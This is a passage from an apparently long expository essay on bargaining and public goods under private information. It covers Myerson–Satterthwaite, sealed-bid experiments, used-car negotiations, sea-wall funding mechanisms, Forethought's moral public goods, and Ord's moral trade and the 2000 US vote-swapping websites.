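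The argument relies on a continuous range of values, because the incentive to lie builds up over small differences in value. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each equally likely. A fixed price of 2, which either side can refuse, then produces every worthwhile sale. But if values in between have even a small probability, no rule can produce every worthwhile sale.

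Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with rules that arrange every worthwhile sale without outside money, but under these rules some traders expect to lose by taking part. In the uniform case, the broker could raise the missing 1/6 by charging each trader an entry fee of 1/12, but only if traders sign up before they know their own values. At that point each expects 1/6 from trading and would pay the fee. A seller who already knows that her value is above about 0.59 expects less than 1/12 and will refuse, as will a buyer who knows that his is below about 0.41.

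### How much the traders lose

If nobody subsidises the sale and both traders already know their values, they have to give up some worthwhile sales. In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that expected gains are highest if the painting sells only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

A simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied achieves this. The seller and the buyer each write down a price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value $v_S$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}v_S + \tfrac14$ and a buyer with value $v_B$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v_B + \tfrac1{12}$.

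We can check the seller's formula. The buyer's offers are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4, so their density is 3/2. If the seller raises her ask $s$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, she gains $\varepsilon/2$ whenever the offer is above $s$, which happens with probability $\tfrac32(\tfrac34 - s)$. She also loses a sale worth $s - v_S$ to her with probability $\tfrac32\varepsilon$. The expected gain and loss are equal when $s - v_S = \tfrac12(\tfrac34 - s)$, which gives the formula above. A seller who values the painting at 0.3 therefore asks for 0.45, while a buyer who values it at 0.5 offers about 0.42. Her ask is above his offer, so they miss a sale worth 0.2 to them in total.

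The expected gains are $\int_{1/4}^1 x(1-x)\,dx = 9/64$, where $x$ is the buyer's value minus the seller's and $1-x$ is its density. If every worthwhile sale happened, the integral would start at 0 and equal 1/6.

| Arrangement | Chance of a sale | Expected gains | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale happens | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best equilibrium | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| One side makes a single final offer | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
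| A broker maximises its own profit | 12.5% | 1/12 (including the broker's profit) | 50% |

In the best equilibrium, the traders miss 44% of worthwhile sales but only 16% of the gains, because the sales they miss are those where the buyer values the painting only slightly more than the seller does. A sponsor would have to pay a subsidy of 1/6 to recover the lost gains of about 0.026, which is more than six times the amount recovered.

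Other distributions can be less favourable. Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang proved in 2022 that, whatever the distributions, a buyer and seller can secure at least about an eighth of the ideal gains if a coin toss decides which of them makes a single final offer. Fei later raised this guarantee to just under a third. The uniform example does far better than these worst-case guarantees.

### Misreporting in a Nash bargain

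The Nash bargaining solution creates a similar incentive to lie. Crawford and Varian studied this in 1979 for two parties dividing a single good. Each party reports a utility function with constant or diminishing returns, and an arbitrator applies the Nash solution to the reports. Both parties get zero if there is no deal.

If the parties report utilities $x^a$ and $(1-x)^b$, the first party's share is $a/(a+b)$. Suppose its true utility is $\sqrt{x}$ and the other party reports a linear function. The first party then gets a third of the good if it reports honestly, but half if it claims linear utility. A party with rapidly diminishing returns looks easy to satisfy, because a small share already gives it much of the utility it could hope for. Crawford and Varian found that claiming linear utility is the best policy whatever the other party reports. If both do this, each gets half, whatever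 their actual utility functions are.

Nothing is wasted in that example, since all of the good still goes to someone who wants it. With more than one resource, misreporting can also destroy gains. In Alice and Bob's earlier exchange, Bob's utility comes from square roots. He could claim an exponent of 0.8 instead of the true 0.5, so that his returns seem to diminish more slowly. Alice could claim that resources Bob spends on her values are worth only half as much to her as her own. If an arbitrator applies the Nash solution to their reports, their true utilities are as follows.

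| Who misreports | Alice's true utility | Bob's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Only Bob | 10.40 | 4.29 |
| Only Alice | 11.55 | 3.53 |
| Both | 10.18 | 3.60 |

Each of them gains by lying to an honest partner, but if both lie, both do worse than if both had been honest. When both lie, each appears to have little use for the other's help, so the arbitrator sees almost nothing worth exchanging. Alice spends about 0.15 units on Bob's values, and he spends about 0.33 on hers. Alice would have done better to tell the truth when Bob lied, but she can't know that he is lying.

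### Laboratory evidence

Economists have tested sealed offers many times with volunteers who receive private values and keep what they earn. In the eight experiments that Radner and Schotter (1989) report in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the available gains, and their bids resembled those in the linear equilibrium. Theory didn't guarantee this result, because the game has many other equilibria, some much less efficient. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) also reports bids close to the equilibrium prediction, over 50 rounds of bargaining.

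People may reach these bids without working out the equilibrium. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, point out that much shallower reasoning produces the same average bids when both values follow the same uniform distribution. Their experiment tested whether traders who name their true values can make bargaining less efficient, using a case where the theorem does not apply. The seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's value was 30 or 90, with even chances. Full efficiency is possible here if the low-cost seller and low-value buyer both name 30 and the other two types both name 70. The subjects did not reach full efficiency, and adding computerised traders who always named their true values did not lower efficiency.

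Talking beforehand helps more than the theory predicts. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found that traders who could communicate before making offers did better than in any equilibrium, especially when they met face to face. They did this by agreeing on a single price that reflected both their values. The theorem still applies when people can talk, since talking is part of the procedure, so traders can exceed its limit only if some of them pass up profitable lies.

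Standard theory gives some reason to expect talk to help, but not this much. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains that messages that don't directly affect payoffs can carry information when people's interests are close enough, but not when those interests are directly opposed. Buyers and sellers fall somewhere in between, because both want a worthwhile sale but disagree about the price.

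Possajennikov and Saran also found that meeting face to face improved efficiency, but some traders still lied about their values and missed worthwhile sales. The timing of communication may also matter. According to Rutgers University's *Efficiency Enhancing Communication in Bilateral Bargaining and in Social Dilemmas* (2015), the summary of a research talk, traders captured 73% of the gains without communication, compared with a theoretical maximum of 84%. They captured 81% if they talked before learning their values, but only 70% if they talked afterwards. This fits the entry-fee example, where people had no reason to hold out before they knew their own values.

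Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, tested a subsidy that should remove the incentive to lie. It pays each side a bonus equal to half the gap between the two offers. The buyer then earns their own value minus the seller's offer, so the buyer's offer affects only whether the sale happens. Each side therefore does best by offering its true value, whatever the other side does.

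An earlier experiment with this bonus had found widespread shading, meaning that buyers offered less than the good was worth to them and sellers asked for more. Parco and Murphy suspected that the instructions had confused people, so they repeated the experiment with 40 students and explained the payoffs much more simply. The students still shaded their offers over 50 rounds. People may find it hard to stop bargaining even when it costs them money. The bonus also has a flaw that better instructions can't fix. If the buyer bids the maximum and the seller asks for nothing, both can profit at the sponsor's expense, even when the seller values the good more than the buyer does.

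### Used cars

In real negotiations, unlike laboratory ones where the experimenter assigns the values, an outsider usually can't tell whether a failed deal was worth making. Larsen (2020) addressed this problem in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, using data on about 265,000 attempts to sell cars at six wholesale auction houses between January 2007 and March 2010. Sellers set a secret minimum price before each auction. If the highest bid was below it, the bidder could negotiate with the seller, usually by phone through the auction house, until one of them accepted an offer or gave up.

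Larsen estimated the distribution of buyers' values from the auction bids. Sellers' responses to the winning bid put limits on the sellers' values, since a seller who accepts a price presumably doesn't value the car above it. Larsen then compared the actual results with two benchmarks. The first is the result if every car sells whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. The second is the best result that any procedure could achieve when both sides have private information.

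About 35% of negotiations failed. In 17–24% of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did but they still didn't reach a deal, which accounts for roughly half or more of the failures. Those missed deals would have produced 12–23% of the available gains.

The theorem explains very little of this loss. Larsen estimates that private information alone would cost only about \$9–59 per car under the best possible procedure. For cars sold by dealers, actual bargaining fell short of that procedure by \$377–1,123. Larsen can't tell whether the traders settled into a bad equilibrium or alternating offers are an inefficient way to bargain. The best possible procedure may also be unrealistic, because its rules could be too complicated and its designer would need to know how both sides' values are distributed. The dollar figures also depend on assumptions, including that buyers'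 values reflect their own customers and stock rather than a shared guess about the car's resale price.

If most of the loss comes from how people bargain, modest changes could help. *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, by Backus, Blake and colleagues, studies a change eBay Germany made in May 2016, when it began letting users of its desktop site, but not its mobile app, attach messages to their price offers. By comparing desktop and mobile negotiations, the paper estimates that breakdowns were 14% less frequent among the people whom the change led to use messages. The benefit grew over time, apparently because regular users learned what to write. In a different set of used-car negotiations, *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, by Larsen, Lu and Zhang, found that the best phone mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the weakest. They did this by helping the two sides agree faster,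 without pushing them to continue when they disagreed.

### Repairs that change the assumptions

The theorem assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a trader however much money they have and whether or not they own the object. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and shows that fully efficient trade can then be possible. A later version finds that this happens if traders are sufficiently risk averse, if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay, or if their utility does not respond too strongly to their private information. It also reports that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. The impossibility may therefore matter less for expensive purchases such as houses than for small ones, where treating people as risk neutral is more reasonable.

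More traders also help. The paper cites several earlier proofs that markets approach full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. With many competitors, a trader who exaggerates has little effect on the price and may lose the sale to someone else. Adding traders works for objects that one person buys and keeps, but not for a project that a large group must share and pay for.

*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) proposes a procedure for two people who must choose a common policy and may have no money to exchange. Each person's score for a policy is the fraction of all possible policies that are no better for that person. The paper calls a compromise fair if it makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible. The scores put both people on a common scale, but the result depends on how one measures the set of possible policies, much as variance normalisation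 depended on options that nobody would choose.

To reach the compromise, the two people play a short game. The first person proposes a set of policies. The second either picks one of them, which ends the game, or proposes another set that is at least as large, from which the first person must choose. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the equilibrium outcomes of this game are exactly the fair compromises.

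Suppose the policies run from 0 to 1, and Caesar wants the lowest number possible while Bibulus wants the highest. If Caesar offers everything from 0 to 0.5, Bibulus can pick 0.5. Bibulus could instead propose everything from 0.5 to 1, but Caesar would then choose 0.5. If Caesar offered only 0 to 0.4, Bibulus could reply with 0.6 to 1 and get 0.6. The size rule therefore gives Caesar a reason to make a generous first offer.

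An arbitrator can run this game without knowing what either player wants. The players do need to know each other's preferences, because Caesar has to predict which sets Bibulus would accept and what he would propose instead. Suppose Bibulus's favourite policy is 0.6, and he likes others less the further they are from it. If Caesar knows this, he can offer everything from 0 to 0.4 together with everything from 0.8 to 1. Bibulus likes nothing in that offer better than 0.4, and any reply at least as large would let Caesar choose 0.4 or something lower, so they end up with 0.4. (Bibulus likes 0.8 just as much, but Caesar can break the tie by extending the lower part of his offer very slightly past 0.4.) If Caesar wrongly thinks that Bibulus wants the highest number possible, he will offer everything up to 0.5 and end up with 0.5. The opposite mistake is worse for him. If Bibulus does want the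 highest number and Caesar makes the two-part offer, Bibulus will pick 1, the worst policy for Caesar.

The multimatum therefore solves the problem of an arbitrator who lacks information, but in the sale of the painting, the buyer and seller lack information about each other. It also doesn't let either player walk away, so a player who prefers the disagreement point to the fair compromise would have to be bound to play before the game begins.

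## A shared project that a large group must pay for

More buyers and sellers make a market work better, but a larger group finds it harder to pay for something its members share. A town's sea wall, for example, is a public good because it protects every resident, including those who paid nothing towards it. If a dollar matters equally to all residents, joint utility maximisation means building the wall whenever it is worth more to them in total than it costs. But only the residents know what the wall is worth to them, and anyone can claim not to worry about floods and hope that the neighbours will pay.

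The Coase theorem in economics holds that people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, tested this claim on yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. They proved that if members' values are private and independent, then under very mild conditions the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows from the start that the project is worthwhile.

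### A sea wall that costs 0.5 a head

Suppose the wall costs 0.5 per resident, and each resident is equally likely to value it at 0.4 or 1. The average value is 0.7, and the wall is worth building if at least a sixth of the residents have the high value, which is practically certain in a town of a thousand.

Two residents can do this easily. If one values the wall at 1 and the other at 0.4, they pay 0.6 and 0.4. If both value it at 1, they pay 0.5 each, and if both value it at 0.4, they don't build. A resident with the high value gains 0.45 on average by being honest. If she claimed the low value, she would pay less when the other resident's value is high, but they wouldn't build when the other's value is low, and her average gain would drop to 0.3.

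In a larger town, her report is less likely to decide whether she gets a wall. Let $Q_H$ be the chance that the wall goes ahead if she reports 1, and $Q_L$ the chance if she reports 0.4. A resident with the low value will pay at most $0.4\,Q_L$ on average, since he would otherwise refuse to take part. If she pretends to be like him, she pays the same and gains at least $0.6\,Q_L$. An honest scheme must leave her at least that much, so she pays at most

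$$Q_H - 0.6\,Q_L = 0.4\,Q_L + (Q_H - Q_L)$$

The most the town can collect from a resident is what a low-value resident pays plus the influence of her own report. If her influence is close to zero, the town can't collect much more than 0.4 from anybody, but the wall costs 0.5 per resident.

Adding up the payments shows that they cover the cost only if $Q_H \ge 1.4\,Q_L$, so a single high report must make the wall at least 40% more likely to be built. The same condition implies that the wall's overall chance of being built is at most three times $Q_H - Q_L$, the influence of a single report.

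No decision rule can give everybody in a large group much influence. *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 1996) finds that influence is greatest under simple majority rule. Among 101 voters whose opinions are like coin tosses, any given vote decides the result about 8% of the time, and among 10,001 voters about 0.8%. The paper also shows that the number of people whose influence exceeds any given threshold has a limit that doesn't depend on the group's size.

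The best voluntary scheme builds the wall only when unusually many residents report the high value. With 100 residents, it needs 57 high reports, or sometimes 56, although 17 would be enough to make the wall worth building.

| Residents | Chance that the wall is worth building | Best possible chance that it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 99% | 68% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 12% |
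| 1,000 | almost 100% | about 1 in 6 million |

If the wall cost 0.4 a head or less, a flat fee of 0.4 would pay for it in a town of any size. The trouble comes when the wall costs more per head than the least interested residents will pay.

### When numbers matter less

The wall's cost grows in proportion to the population. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) examines the case where the cost grows more slowly and members may value the project at anything from zero upwards. It shows that the most a voluntary scheme can collect on average grows only with the square root of the number of members. For instance, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 10,000 people value the project at about 5,000 in total, but no voluntary scheme can collect more than about 23 from them on average. For a million people, the limit is about 230.

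A project whose cost grows faster than the square root of the population therefore has almost no chance of going ahead in a large enough group. If the cost grows more slowly, Xi and Xie's scheme makes the project almost certain to go ahead, and the organisers only need to know the average of people's values. Hellwig (2003), in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, reached a more hopeful conclusion than Mailath and Postlewaite because Hellwig assumed that the cost doesn't depend on how many people benefit. A weather forecast, for example, costs about as much to make for a thousand people as for a million.

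The sea wall example also assumes that knowing one resident's value doesn't help predict another's. If values are correlated, the organisers could in theory make each payment depend on how well a resident's report fits everyone else's, so that liars expect to lose money. Earlier work showed that even a slight correlation can be enough. But the organisers would need to know exactly how residents' beliefs about each other vary with their own values.

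Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, doubt that anyone could know this in a large group. They studied schemes that use only the overall distribution of reports, and allowed neighbours to have very similar values as long as distant residents' values are nearly independent. As the group grows, the outcome of any such scheme stops depending on what people report. Either almost nothing changes, or some people have to accept a change that hurts them. (The proof doesn't cover uncertainty that affects the whole group at once, such as whether storms are getting worse.)

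Lehrer and Neeman's real-world example is the American oil industry. Several people often own the land above a single oil field, and they would produce more in total if one operator ran all of it, an arrangement called unitisation. People generally agreed that unitisation was efficient, yet Lehrer and Neeman cite a finding by the economists Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins that as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully unitised in 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery of petroleum. Hidden values may not be the whole explanation, because owners who know each other's values can still hold out for a larger share.

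### Why large markets do better

In a double auction, buyers and sellers submit sealed prices, and the auctioneer sets a single price that balances supply and demand. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, found that when there are $m$ buyers and $m$ sellers, traders misreport their values by only an amount on the order of $1/m$ to move the price in their favour. The resulting inefficiency is on the order of $1/m^2$, so having ten times as many traders reduces it about a hundredfold. It shrinks this fast because small misreports block few trades, and the blocked trades are worth little.

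A trader in a large market gains little by lying and still risks losing the sale. But a resident who understates how much a sea wall is worth to them pays less, and the lie almost certainly doesn't change whether the wall is built.

A group can make its project more like a market if it can exclude people who don't pay. Suppose a toll bridge costs 0.45 a head and people value it at 0.4 or 1, as before. The town could sell passes for 0.7 and let everyone else enter a draw that gives them an even chance of buying one for 0.4. People with the high value would gain 0.3 on average either way, so they would have no reason to understate their value. The revenue would cover the cost, and the average gain would be 0.15 a head, compared with 0.25 if everyone could cross. If the bridge cost 0.5 a head, the town would have to charge 1 and exclude everyone with the low value, which would leave no gain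 for anyone. This method can't pay for a sea wall, because the town can't exclude residents from its protection.

### Making everyone take part

Most other repairs drop the participation constraint. Clarke–Groves payments make truthful reporting each resident's best choice, whatever the others report. In one version, every resident pays an equal share of the cost if the wall is built, and anyone whose report changes the decision also pays a tax equal to the loss that change causes the others.

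Suppose three residents value a wall at 1, 0.4 and 0.4, and it costs 1.5. If each pays 0.5 towards it, the first gains 0.5 and the other two lose 0.1 each. The wall goes ahead only because the first resident wants it, so she pays a tax of 0.2. She can't reduce the tax by understating her value, because the tax depends only on what the other two report. She can avoid it only by giving up the wall, which is worth more to her than her share and the tax together.

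The town cannot give the 0.2 in tax to the two residents who lost out, because they could then increase the payment by exaggerating their losses, so the money has to leave the group. This waste matters less in a large town, where one report hardly ever changes the decision.

The town could instead keep participation voluntary and charge each resident only the lowest value they could have reported without stopping the wall from being built. Residents would still do best by reporting their true values, but in a large town almost everyone would pay 0.4, leaving the town 0.1 per resident short of the wall's cost. Xi and Xie note that even the Clarke–Groves scheme with the smallest deficit can have a deficit that grows with the population.

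The d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet mechanism keeps all the money inside the group. It pays each resident an amount equal to the average effect of their report on the others, calculated over what the others might report, and the others fund this payment. A resident's own report doesn't change what they owe towards the others' payments, so they have no reason to lie. The averages depend on how likely each value is, so the organisers have to know these probabilities. Honesty is also a resident's best choice only if the others are honest.

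Suppose two residents split the cost equally. A resident who reports a value of 0.4 receives 0.25, one who reports 1 receives 0.2, and each pays what the other receives. A resident with the low value then expects to lose 0.025 by taking part, so this mechanism also needs compulsion, even though the two could have reached a voluntary deal.

In a large town, both mechanisms charge everyone about 0.5, because a report that almost never changes the decision earns almost no bonus and incurs almost no tax. About half the residents gain 0.5 and the other half lose 0.1. The compulsory shares raise the money, and the extra payments ensure the decision reflects how much people care. An ordinary vote would not do this. If 30% of residents value the wall at 1 and the rest at 0.4, the average value is 0.58, so the wall is worth building, but 70% would vote against paying 0.5 for it.

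In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell proposes a version for governments that can tax large populations. It rewards honesty whatever others do, chooses efficiently and comes close to balancing the budget when the population is large. It also avoids an oddity of Clarke's scheme, which can tax a resident for blocking a project even though nothing gets built.

People would pay willingly if they signed up before learning their values, when each expects to gain 0.2. The same was true of the broker's entry fee in the sale of the painting. Residents who already know their values may reasonably object. The participation constraint also protects them from an authority that wants to charge them for its favourite projects.

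### Moral public goods

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses public goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Often nobody values these goods enough to pay for them alone, but everyone would be better off if they all paid.

Forethought, a research organisation, imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with private goods, which only they value, such as simulations of themselves, or with "consensium", which everyone values. A galaxy of private goods is worth a thousand times as much to its owner as a galaxy of consensium. Acting alone, each owner would choose private goods. But if they all choose consensium, each gives up one galaxy of private goods for a million galaxies of consensium, and ends up a thousand times better off.

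Forethought acknowledges that this deal invites free-riding. In its larger example, ten billion people have \$10,000 each and value a dollar of private luxuries five billion times as much as a dollar of consensium. Under the utility function Forethought assumes, each person gets about 260 units of utility if everyone acts alone and 505 if everyone cooperates. Someone who keeps spending on themselves while the others cooperate gets about 755. Selling passes can't prevent this free-riding, because nobody can stop a person from valuing a good that exists.

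Forethought initially hoped that voluntary contracts would solve this. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, each signature is decisive, but one refusal voids the contract. If 90% is enough, people can hope that the contract will succeed without them.

Suppose 1,000 people can each pay \$1, and the contract is worth \$9 to each of them if at least 900 sign. Signing is worthwhile only if the chance of being exactly the 900th signatory is at least an eighth of the chance that 900 others sign anyway. In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability, Forethought finds that the contract succeeds 33% of the time. With 100 million people who would each get \$900 of value for \$1, it succeeds only 0.001% of the time. (Exactly 900 of the 1,000 could also agree to sign while the other 100 free-ride, but then one refusal would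 again be fatal.)

The contract can succeed if the stakes are higher. If the same 100 million people value consensium a hundred times more, Forethought puts the chance of success at 99%. The incentive to sign also grows roughly with the square root of the number of people, because each person's chance of being decisive falls roughly with that square root while the amount of consensium at stake grows in proportion to the number. If people value private goods $R$ times as much as consensium, a perfectly coordinated group needs only slightly more than $R$ members before consensium is worth funding, while a voluntary group needs a number comparable to $R^2$.

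Hidden preferences lead to a similar requirement. Suppose each of a million people privately values a dollar spent on consensium at between zero and a thousandth of a dollar of their own money. That dollar is then worth about \$500 to the group, but by the reasoning behind Xi and Xie's result, the best voluntary scheme would fund consensium only about 10% of the time, even ignoring limits on what people can afford. With 100 million people, the figure rises to about 90%.

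Mailath and Postlewaite's result therefore doesn't rule out voluntary funding of moral public goods. The sea wall was worth the same to each resident whatever the town's size, whereas consensium is worth more to each person when more people contribute. But a voluntary scheme can need more members than it could ever recruit. If people value private goods five billion times as much, as in Forethought's larger example, it would need more than $10^{19}$.

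Other voluntary schemes have similar weaknesses. Dominant assurance contracts pay signatories a little if the contract fails, but this gives people no reason to sign if they expect the contract to succeed without them. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, so it needs outside money, and donors can exploit it by posing as several people. Forethought also cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato that, within some classes of one-shot mechanisms, no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone contributes.

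Forethought thinks schemes with several rounds might do better, but *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* gives some reason for caution. It studies people with private costs who can join a collective effort at any time. Some people always join at the start, so success is possible, but participation can also stall short of the goal.

Future technology could make free-riding harder to prevent. Someone who expects to be asked to help fund consensium could alter their own values so that they no longer care about it. They would then honestly refuse to pay, and the organisers would have to leave them out of the deal. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would be left to fund it. The organisers could commit to including everyone who had ever cared about consensium, but they would have to do so before people changed their values, and they would need a way to check what those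 people used to value.

For these reasons, Forethought prefers taxation, combined with a wide distribution of power so that many people's shared values count. Taxation avoids having to persuade each person to pay, but it can make people pay for goods they don't value, and majorities might agree on something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

Without taxation or some other way to coordinate, a group that shares power widely can spend less on consensium than a dictator would. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of what they spend on private goods plus the square root of what everyone together spends on consensium. By Forethought's formulas, a dictator would spend half of all resources on consensium. A hundred people with equal shares would spend about 99% on it if they coordinated, but only about 1% if they didn't. If people instead set aside a fixed share of their income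 for moral causes, as many seem to do today, coordination would not increase their spending.

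## Vote swaps and cancelled donations between people with opposed aims

People on opposite sides of a moral or political question can sometimes strike a deal without a tax or any authority to enforce it. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher. Rebecca is about to give \$1,000 to a group fighting a gun control bill, and Christopher is about to give the same amount to a group supporting it. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the \$2,000 to Oxfam instead, an anti-poverty charity they both approve of.

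Ord calls this moral trade, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. The two sides can care about different issues. In another of his examples, Victoria worries about farm animals and Paul worries about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about much more.

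Trades like Rebecca and Christopher's can work even if each side thinks its own campaign uses money better. Suppose each believes the other achieves only half as much per dollar. Each side then expects the two original gifts to have the same net effect as \$500 for its own campaign. The trade sends \$2,000 to Oxfam instead, so it is worth making for a side that values a dollar for Oxfam more than 25 cents for its campaign.

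Some trades need a coin toss. Ord considers two people who could achieve more by spending an afternoon on the same project, but each would rather work alone than join the other's project. Suppose working alone is worth 5 to each, and teaming up is worth 9 to the person whose project they choose and 4 to the other. Neither will agree to join the other for 4, but tossing a coin to choose the project gives each an expected 6.5. The winner could also compensate the loser by moving some donations to the loser's favourite charity.

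### Two kinds of trust

Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each value \$1,000 for their own side at 1, \$1,000 for the other side at −1, and \$1,000 for Oxfam at 0.3.

| Rebecca gives to | Christopher gives to | Rebecca's utility | Christopher's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun rights | Gun control | 0 | 0 |
| Oxfam | Oxfam | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gun rights | Oxfam | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| Oxfam | Gun control | −0.7 | 1.3 |

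Whatever Christopher does, Rebecca does better by giving to gun rights, and he has the same reason to give to gun control. If both act on this, each gets 0 instead of 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. To avoid it, each needs what Ord calls factual trust, confidence that the other will do what they promised. This trust is easier in a shop, where the customer can see the fruit and the grocer can see the money. It is harder for Victoria, because she can't see what Paul eats and their deal has no end date.

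Each also needs counterfactual trust, confidence that the other would not have done the same thing without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria gains nothing from the deal. In bargaining theory, counterfactual trust concerns where the disagreement point is, whereas factual trust concerns whether the parties will carry out the compromise. Ord thinks counterfactual trust is especially hard to establish, because Paul himself may not know whether he would have become a vegetarian in a few years anyway. Friends are more likely to be honest about this, but they are also more likely to have helped each other without a deal.

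A person's moral theory can affect how much others trust them. Ord points out that most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their results, tell people to break a deal if nobody can enforce it and their reputation won't suffer. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is always wrong is a safer partner.

### The vote swaps of 2000

Ord's best-known practical examples are exchanges of votes, which legislators often make. A senator who holds the balance of power may support several government bills in return for one policy, and each side can check the public record to see how the other voted. Ordinary voters who tried to swap votes in the 2000 US presidential election had no such record to check.

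The Electoral College chooses the president, and almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the most votes there. The contest between George W. Bush and Al Gore was close, and many Democrats feared that votes for Ralph Nader of the Green Party would make Gore lose the swing states, which either main candidate could win. Nader's supporters wanted him to get 5% of the national vote, which would qualify his party for federal funding at the next election, and a vote in any state counted towards that total.

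A Nader supporter in a swing state could therefore promise to vote for Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state, where the result was not in doubt, promised to vote for Nader. Nader's national total would stay the same, but Gore would gain a vote where it could affect the result. The Ninth Circuit's *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), a federal appeals court ruling on these swaps, gives the example of a state where 49% support Bush, 48% Gore and 3% Nader. If all the Nader supporters prefer Gore to Bush and swap their votes, Gore wins the state by 51% to 49%.

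Two websites that arranged swaps, votexchange2000.com and voteswap2000.com, opened on 23 and 26 October, about two weeks before the election. Voteswap2000.com used polls to classify the states and, by email, put each Nader supporter in a swing state in touch with a Gore supporter in a safe state. It left out states that were only leaning towards one candidate, states where Nader was not on the ballot, and Maine and Nebraska, which divide their electoral votes by district.

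The site matched 5,041 people, but nobody knows how many of them swapped votes. Because the ballot is secret, no voter could check how their partner had voted. The site called a swap "just a friendly agreement" and advised people to swap with someone they already knew and trusted.

Nader supporters in swing states had more reason to cheat than the Gore supporters in safe states with whom they swapped votes. Suppose a Nader supporter values any vote for Nader at 3 and a swing-state vote for Gore at 2. Without a swap, he votes for Nader and gets 3. If both partners keep their promises, he gets 5, from his own vote for Gore and his partner's vote for Nader. If he breaks his promise and she keeps hers, Nader gets two votes and he gets 6. She would gain little by cheating, because her vote for Gore in a safe state would change almost nothing.

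A Gore supporter who agrees to swap still has to worry about what the Nader supporter would have done otherwise. If he would have voted for Gore anyway for fear of a Bush victory, she gains nothing by voting for Nader. Gore supporters could also cheat by using several email addresses to promise the same vote to several Nader supporters, getting a swing-state vote from each.

### The threat of prosecution and Porter v. Bowen

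On 30 October, Bill Jones, California's secretary of state, wrote to the owners of voteswap2000.com that brokering votes was a crime and that he might prosecute them. They immediately shut down the matching system, which had run for four days. The owners of votexchange2000.com heard about the letter and did the same. Jones took no action against websites that recommended vote swapping but didn't match people. Officials in Oregon and Minnesota also thought swapping was illegal, while those in Maine, Michigan and Nebraska thought it was legal.

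The websites' owners sued, along with two voters who had wanted to use them. In August 2007, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Jones had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. California had argued that it was preventing corruption, fraud and the subversion of the Electoral College. The court replied that a vote swap differs from a vote sale because neither voter makes a private profit, and that the Electoral College would have worked as before.

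The court took the risk of fraud more seriously. People could lie about where they lived or how they meant to vote, or trade the same vote several times. But there was no evidence that anyone had done so, the sites had warned their users, and California hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. The court did not decide whether a state could require identity checks. It also decided that Jones did not owe damages, because the law had been unclear in 2000. The court refused to rehear the case in *Porter v. Jones* (2008), and Judge Kleinfeld dissented.

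The lack of evidence of fraud was a good reason not to shut the websites down, but it is weak evidence that swappers kept their word. The websites stopped matching people more than a week before election day, and a broken promise would have left no trace afterwards.

American voters paired up to swap votes again in 2004, through sites such as VotePair, and in 2016. Ord says the sites of 2000 and 2004 let thousands of people post offers. In Britain, a Liberal Democrat in a seat that Labour might win from the Conservatives can swap with a Labour supporter in a seat that the Liberal Democrats might win. Totals for these schemes count offers or matches, because nobody can count the swaps that voters carried out.

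### Sending both sides' donations to charity

Money is easier to monitor than votes. In 2012, three founders proposed Repledge, a website that would cancel donations to opposing candidates and send the money to charity. One of them, the law professor Eric Zolt, called it "Match.com for political opposites" (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2012).

If supporters pledged \$1,000 to one candidate and \$700 to the other, \$1,400 would go to the donors' chosen charities and \$300 to the first candidate. Each donor on the larger side would contribute to the campaign's share in proportion to their pledge. For example, if ten people pledged \$100 each to one candidate and twenty people pledged \$20 each to the other, the totals would be \$1,000 and \$400, so each \$100 pledge would send \$60 to the campaign and \$40 to charity.

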